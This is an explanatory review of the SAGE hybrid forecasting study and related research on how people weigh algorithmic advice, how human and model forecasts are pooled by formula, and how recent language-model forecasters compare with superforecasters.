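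For geopolitical questions, whether advice is labelled human or algorithmic may matter less than either literature suggests. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. Persuasion depended on how far the advice was from their initial belief and how confident the advisor was compared with them. Both authors had worked on SAGE, and their result fits the suspicion that its volunteers were responding partly to the model's confidence.

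In *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, Himmelstein (2022) summarized three earlier studies in which people revised their forecasts only about half the time, whether the advice came from an expert, an algorithm or a mixture. The advice was always a pooled crowd forecast and would have improved accuracy on average. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which people had to ask for advice before seeing it. They tended to choose advisors that combined human and algorithmic forecasts, but the source again made no difference to how they revised. Much of the discount in SAGE could therefore come from a general reluctance to take advice from any source.

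### Helping people to weigh a model better

Letting people adjust a model can make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict students' rankings on a mathematics test. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Another group saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who hadn't seen its forecasts. By the SAGE study's logic, this implies an α of about 0.44, or more than half the weight on the model. The researchers had told this group that the model was sophisticated and how large its average error was. SAGE's interactive group could also adjust its model, but rarely did.

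Abeliuk and colleagues suggested showing forecasters how well the model was likely to do on each question. Later experiments support the idea. In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) found that people used a source's advice more when they were told its accuracy, whether the source was an algorithm, an expert or a combination, and that they used the more accurate sources most. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2025) found that showing people the accuracy of both judgmental and algorithmic forecasts could stop feedback on results from changing which kind they preferred.

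SAGE would have had trouble providing such a guide. Benjamin and colleagues looked for features of a question or its data that predicted whether the model would beat people, and found no clear pattern. Late in the second trial, they had enough results to train a program to spot model forecasts that were worse than equal probabilities. It scored 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.60 at spotting model forecasts that would beat the best pooled human forecast.

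A reliability figure also doesn't show what the model has left out. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they had useful information that it lacked, and this raised their errors by 20–61%. Showing them which variables the algorithm used cut errors by 25%. With SAGE's gasoline question, a forecaster who knew that a new tax would add 8 shillings a litre should have added 8 shillings to the model's 110 rather than averaging 110 with their own guess, which would use only part of what they knew.

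Making advice less convenient may also help. In the 2025 experiments on requested advice, charging people for advice made them choose more carefully when to ask, and the advice they requested improved their accuracy more. SAGE's model forecast was free and always on the page.

SAGE's own remedy was the half-hour training course in the second trial. Forecasters took it once, in their second active week, and could reread it later. An animated version worked better than a static one, but people who saw the animation also made slightly more forecasts per question and attempted about 5% more questions, so part of its advantage may have come from extra effort. Benjamin and colleagues did not estimate α for trained and untrained forecasters, so the course's gain of 0.56 standard deviations in accuracy may not have come from weighing the model better.

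## Combining human and model forecasts by formula

A model forecast that people ignore can still be useful if a formula averages it with theirs. SAGE's first-trial volunteers kept 86% of their own view on average, but a formula's designers can base the model's weight on past results. The formula can also include the model's forecast when forecasters never opened the chart or were in a group without one.

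Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, reversed the roles by showing two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the median forecast of a human crowd and letting them revise their answers. The models' accuracy improved by 17–28%, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts produced more accurate forecasts.

### How SAGE pooled forecasts

Each day, SAGE's formula used only the most recent 40% of the forecasts on a question, and gave the older of those less weight. It gave more weight to forecasters who had good track records, who revised often and in small steps, or who wrote longer justifications with sources and numbers.

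The team also corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence. Individuals tend to be overconfident, so the formula moved their probabilities away from 0% and 100%. The average of a crowd tends to be underconfident, because each person has only part of the evidence. If several people each reach 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%. A common correction raises the odds to a power. At 70% the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and raising them to the power 1.5 gives 3.56, which is a probability of 78%. A power below 1 moves the probability toward 50% instead. The best SAGE formula made pooled forecasts less extreme at the start of the season and slightly more extreme by the end.

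In *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020), Huang, Abeliuk, Morstatter and colleagues tested similar steps on 375 SAGE questions. An average that favoured recent forecasts had a Brier score of 0.321. Correcting for confidence lowered it to 0.319, and weighting people by past accuracy produced most of the improvement, lowering it to 0.304.

Their own method, which learned weights from the wording of the question, the forecaster and the time, scored 0.251. That score may make the method look better than it is, because they trained it on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, so it could learn from questions that closed after the ones it was tested on. Early in the second trial, too few questions had closed to train complicated methods well, and Benjamin and colleagues found that most of these methods did worse than the simpler formula.

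The model entered the pool with the weight of several people. In SAGE's best formula, it counted as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series and as four on other questions, where the models were cruder. If everyone in the pool has equal weight and n people have answered a data question, the model's share is

8 / (8 + n).

The model's forecast gets half the weight when it is combined with forecasts from 8 people, and a tenth when it is combined with forecasts from 72. If the people average 40% and the model's forecast is 70%, the pooled forecast is 55% with 8 people and 43% with 72. With about 49 people, the model's weight is 14%, the same weight that volunteers gave it in the first trial.

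The model's share was also larger when the human forecasts were old or came from people with poor records. An earlier version of the formula gave the model a fixed fraction of the whole crowd's weight, such as a quarter, so its share was the same whether 8 people or 72 had answered.

### The gain over the human-only system

SAGE's best official entry in the second trial had an average Brier score of 0.3065 over 398 questions, about 10% better than the 0.3398 of the no-aid system's best entry. The gain was small compared with the variation between questions (Cohen's d = 0.126). Both scores make the systems look better than they were, because each comes from the entry that turned out best among up to 40 official ones. Among the experimental entries, where teams could try riskier ideas, SAGE's best scored 0.3052 and the no-aid system's best 0.3325, a gain of 8%.

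Benjamin and colleagues then rebuilt the official result in steps to see where the gain came from:

| What went into the forecast | Approximate Brier score | Share of the gain so far |
|---|---|---|
| No-aid forecasters, best no-aid formula | 0.340 | 0% |
| No-aid forecasters, SAGE's formula for people | 0.330 | 31% |
| No-aid and SAGE forecasters, SAGE's formula for people | 0.308 | 97% |
| The same, with models added to the formula | 0.3065 | 100% |

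Almost a third of the gain came from better arithmetic, mainly from pushing the crowd's average less far towards 0% or 100%. This required no models or new forecasters.

The largest step accounts for about two-thirds of the gain and is the hardest to interpret. SAGE's best entry added its own forecasters' predictions to those of the no-aid group, which doubled the crowd from 538 people to 1,085. About two-thirds of the added people could see model forecasts, but they also had charts or news articles, some had taken the training course, and all had used a different website. Any of these differences, or the larger crowd itself, could have contributed to the gain.

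Adding SAGE's forecasters improved the score by about 0.022, and crowd size alone probably doesn't explain all of that. In a separate simulation, Benjamin and colleagues discarded 38% of the forecasts at random, and the pooled score worsened only from 0.397 to 0.402. The comparison is rough because the simulation started from a much worse score. A better test would add equal numbers of people with and without model access to the same pool. SAGE's closest test compared pooled forecasts by model access, and the 6% advantage was not statistically significant.

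Adding models to the formula supplied the last 3% of the gain, or about 0.001 on the Brier scale. The benefit was larger, at 2–3%, on questions that SAGE's strongest model covered, but that was not statistically significant either. The order of the steps probably reduced the models' measured contribution, because they were added last, when the pool already included people who had seen model forecasts and used them a little. The models might have contributed more if they had been added first, to the no-aid forecasters alone.

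SAGE as a whole beat the human-only system, but nobody can tell how much of the margin came from its models. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that including models in the website and the formula "was key to improving accuracy", which is a stronger claim than their breakdown supports.

### When a less accurate model helps

The best of the 28 models the team considered was a simple average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, a method that predicts from past values and gives recent ones more weight. It clearly beat a neural network. This model and ARIMA alone both beat the average human forecast, but they were slightly less accurate than the best formula for pooling the chart-only group's forecasts.

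In 2021 Morstatter told USC Viterbi that his teammates' early belief that machines would outperform humans was "a hypothesis proven false". The second trial supports him only when the models are compared with a crowd whose forecasts were pooled well. Even then the crowd won by a small margin, partly because a few model forecasts were terrible.

A model can be less accurate than the crowd and still improve the combined forecast. Suppose a crowd gives 80% to an event that happens and 40% to one that doesn't, for an average Brier score of 0.20. A model gives the same events 50% and 10%, and scores 0.26. Averaging the two forecasts gives 65% and 25%, which scores 0.185, better than either. The model's probability for the first event was much too low, but its probability for the second was closer to the outcome than the crowd's.

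Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show that on yes/no questions the best mix of crowd and model forecasts gives the model a positive weight if it tends to be lower than the crowd where the crowd is too high, and higher where the crowd is too low. In the example, the best mix gives the model a third of the weight, producing forecasts of 70% and 30% and a score of 0.18. If the differences between the model's forecasts and the crowd's are unrelated to the crowd's errors, including the model does not improve the forecast, no matter how often the two differ.

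They tested this on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a betting market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of four language models, working without internet search, had errors about 25% larger than those of the existing forecasts (after correction for over- and underconfidence). Combining the language models' forecasts with the existing ones by formula still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The models contributed more on questions where few people had bet or forecast.

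In SAGE, the Brier scores of the best model and the best human pool had a correlation of only 0.3 across questions, so a question that was hard for one was often manageable for the other. Combining their forecasts could therefore help, but the correlation doesn't show by how much, because a Brier score measures the size of an error and not its direction. Averaging helps most when one forecast is too high and the other too low.

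The small gain from SAGE's models may also reflect double counting. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their language models the existing forecast first, the models' answers were no longer independent of it, so combining the two helped about half as much. Many of SAGE's forecasters had also seen a model forecast before answering, so the formula was partly adding information the crowd already had.

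### Stretching a small crowd

IARPA wanted to ask more questions without recruiting more people, and a model is most useful when few people have answered. Benjamin and colleagues simulated a shortage by deleting randomly chosen users from the pool and recalculating its accuracy, with and without models in the formula. As the crowd shrank, the forecasts that included models lost less accuracy. The formula makes this result likely, because deleting people raises the model's share of the combined forecast. Going from 72 people to 8 raises it from 10% to 50%.

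The test covered only questions with the strongest model, so it doesn't show that models can replace people on questions about elections or resignations. It also assumed that the remaining people would forecast as they had before. In a real expansion, the same people would spread their time over more questions and might put less thought into each.

In another simulation, the team collected fewer human forecasts by repeatedly removing the worst performers as questions closed and by no longer collecting them on questions where people already agreed. The pooled score improved from 0.397 to 0.375 with 38% of the forecasts. This reduction did not depend on the models.

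### Using a second person to settle disagreements

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a much simpler rule. One person and a machine each answer yes or no without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision. Otherwise, a second person decides.

Compared with the machine alone, the rule corrects a mistake when the machine is wrong and both people are right, and introduces one when the machine is right and both people are wrong. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The rule corrects mistakes in 0.2 × 0.7² = 9.8% of cases and introduces them in 0.8 × 0.3² = 7.2%, so it is right 82.6% of the time. A majority vote of three people would be right 78.4% of the time. But if the machine is right 90% of the time, the rule corrects mistakes in 4.9%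 of cases and introduces them in 8.1%, so the machine alone is more accurate.

Berger's team tried the rule on data from the second SAGE trial, using 1,055 forecasts by 111 members of the chart-only group on 52 yes/no questions. The machine was the team's best model, the average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing. The rule was about 10 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28% fewer human judgments. It also beat votes by as many as 15 people. But it was less accurate than the machine alone, as in all six datasets Berger and colleagues examined, which included skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. In the SAGE data, people agreed with each other far more than with the machine, which makes two people more likely to be wrong together and overrule a correct machine.

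This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, in which the best human pool was slightly ahead of the same model, because the two analyses measured different things. Berger and colleagues turned every human probability above 50% into a yes and every one below into a no. If a model gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen, that then counts as one mistake, the same as if it had given 51%. Under the Brier score, the 99% forecast gets a penalty of 1.96 and the 51% forecast gets 0.52, and SAGE's models made a few of the extreme errors.

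The human forecast was also weaker in the reanalysis, because a vote of up to 15 people lacks the skill weights and confidence corrections of SAGE's formula. The researchers tuned the probability at which the machine's forecast counted as a yes to maximize accuracy, but left the human threshold at 50%. The results held when they chose the threshold on some questions and tested it on others, so the tuning was not just a fit to chance, but it still gave the machine a correction that the people didn't get. The reanalysis covered only 52 questions, all of one type, so the machine's lead may not hold in the rest of the competition.

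Berger and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which found that human–AI combinations often do worse than the better of the two alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, combining the best human's predictions with the best language model's gave worse results than the model alone.

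*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of the forecasting literature, is more favourable and finds that hybrids often improve accuracy, though much depends on what they are compared with. SAGE's main result is that it beat a human-only system, which is easier than beating both the humans and the machine. On the questions its strongest model covered, the evidence that SAGE beat both is the 2–3% gain from adding models to the formula, and that gain could be due to chance.

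### Language models against expert forecasters

SAGE's formula could treat its model as eight average forecasters because the model was roughly as good as a crowd of ordinary people. The best AI systems of 2026 are about as good as experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test in July. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from data series, the kind that suited SAGE's models.

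The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses statistics to estimate how they would compare with AI systems on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable over time.

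Contests against people forecasting the same questions at the same time avoid that problem, and they also show near-parity. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one of the competing AI systems, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Summer Cup in August, including first. In Wilson's summer comparison, if the professionals gave the correct answer a 50% probability, a typical forecast from the bot team would be 49.9%, up from about 41% in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

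Most leading systems are specialised, with software that searches for news and combines several forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these systems.

Pooling has helped these systems too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages independent forecasts from a language model, has another AI agent resolve disagreements, and recalibrates the result, much as SAGE corrected its crowd for underconfidence. With all three steps, it matched superforecasters. But a larger pool is not always better. In Wilson's summer data, the median forecast of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, because the weaker bots counted as much as the strongest.
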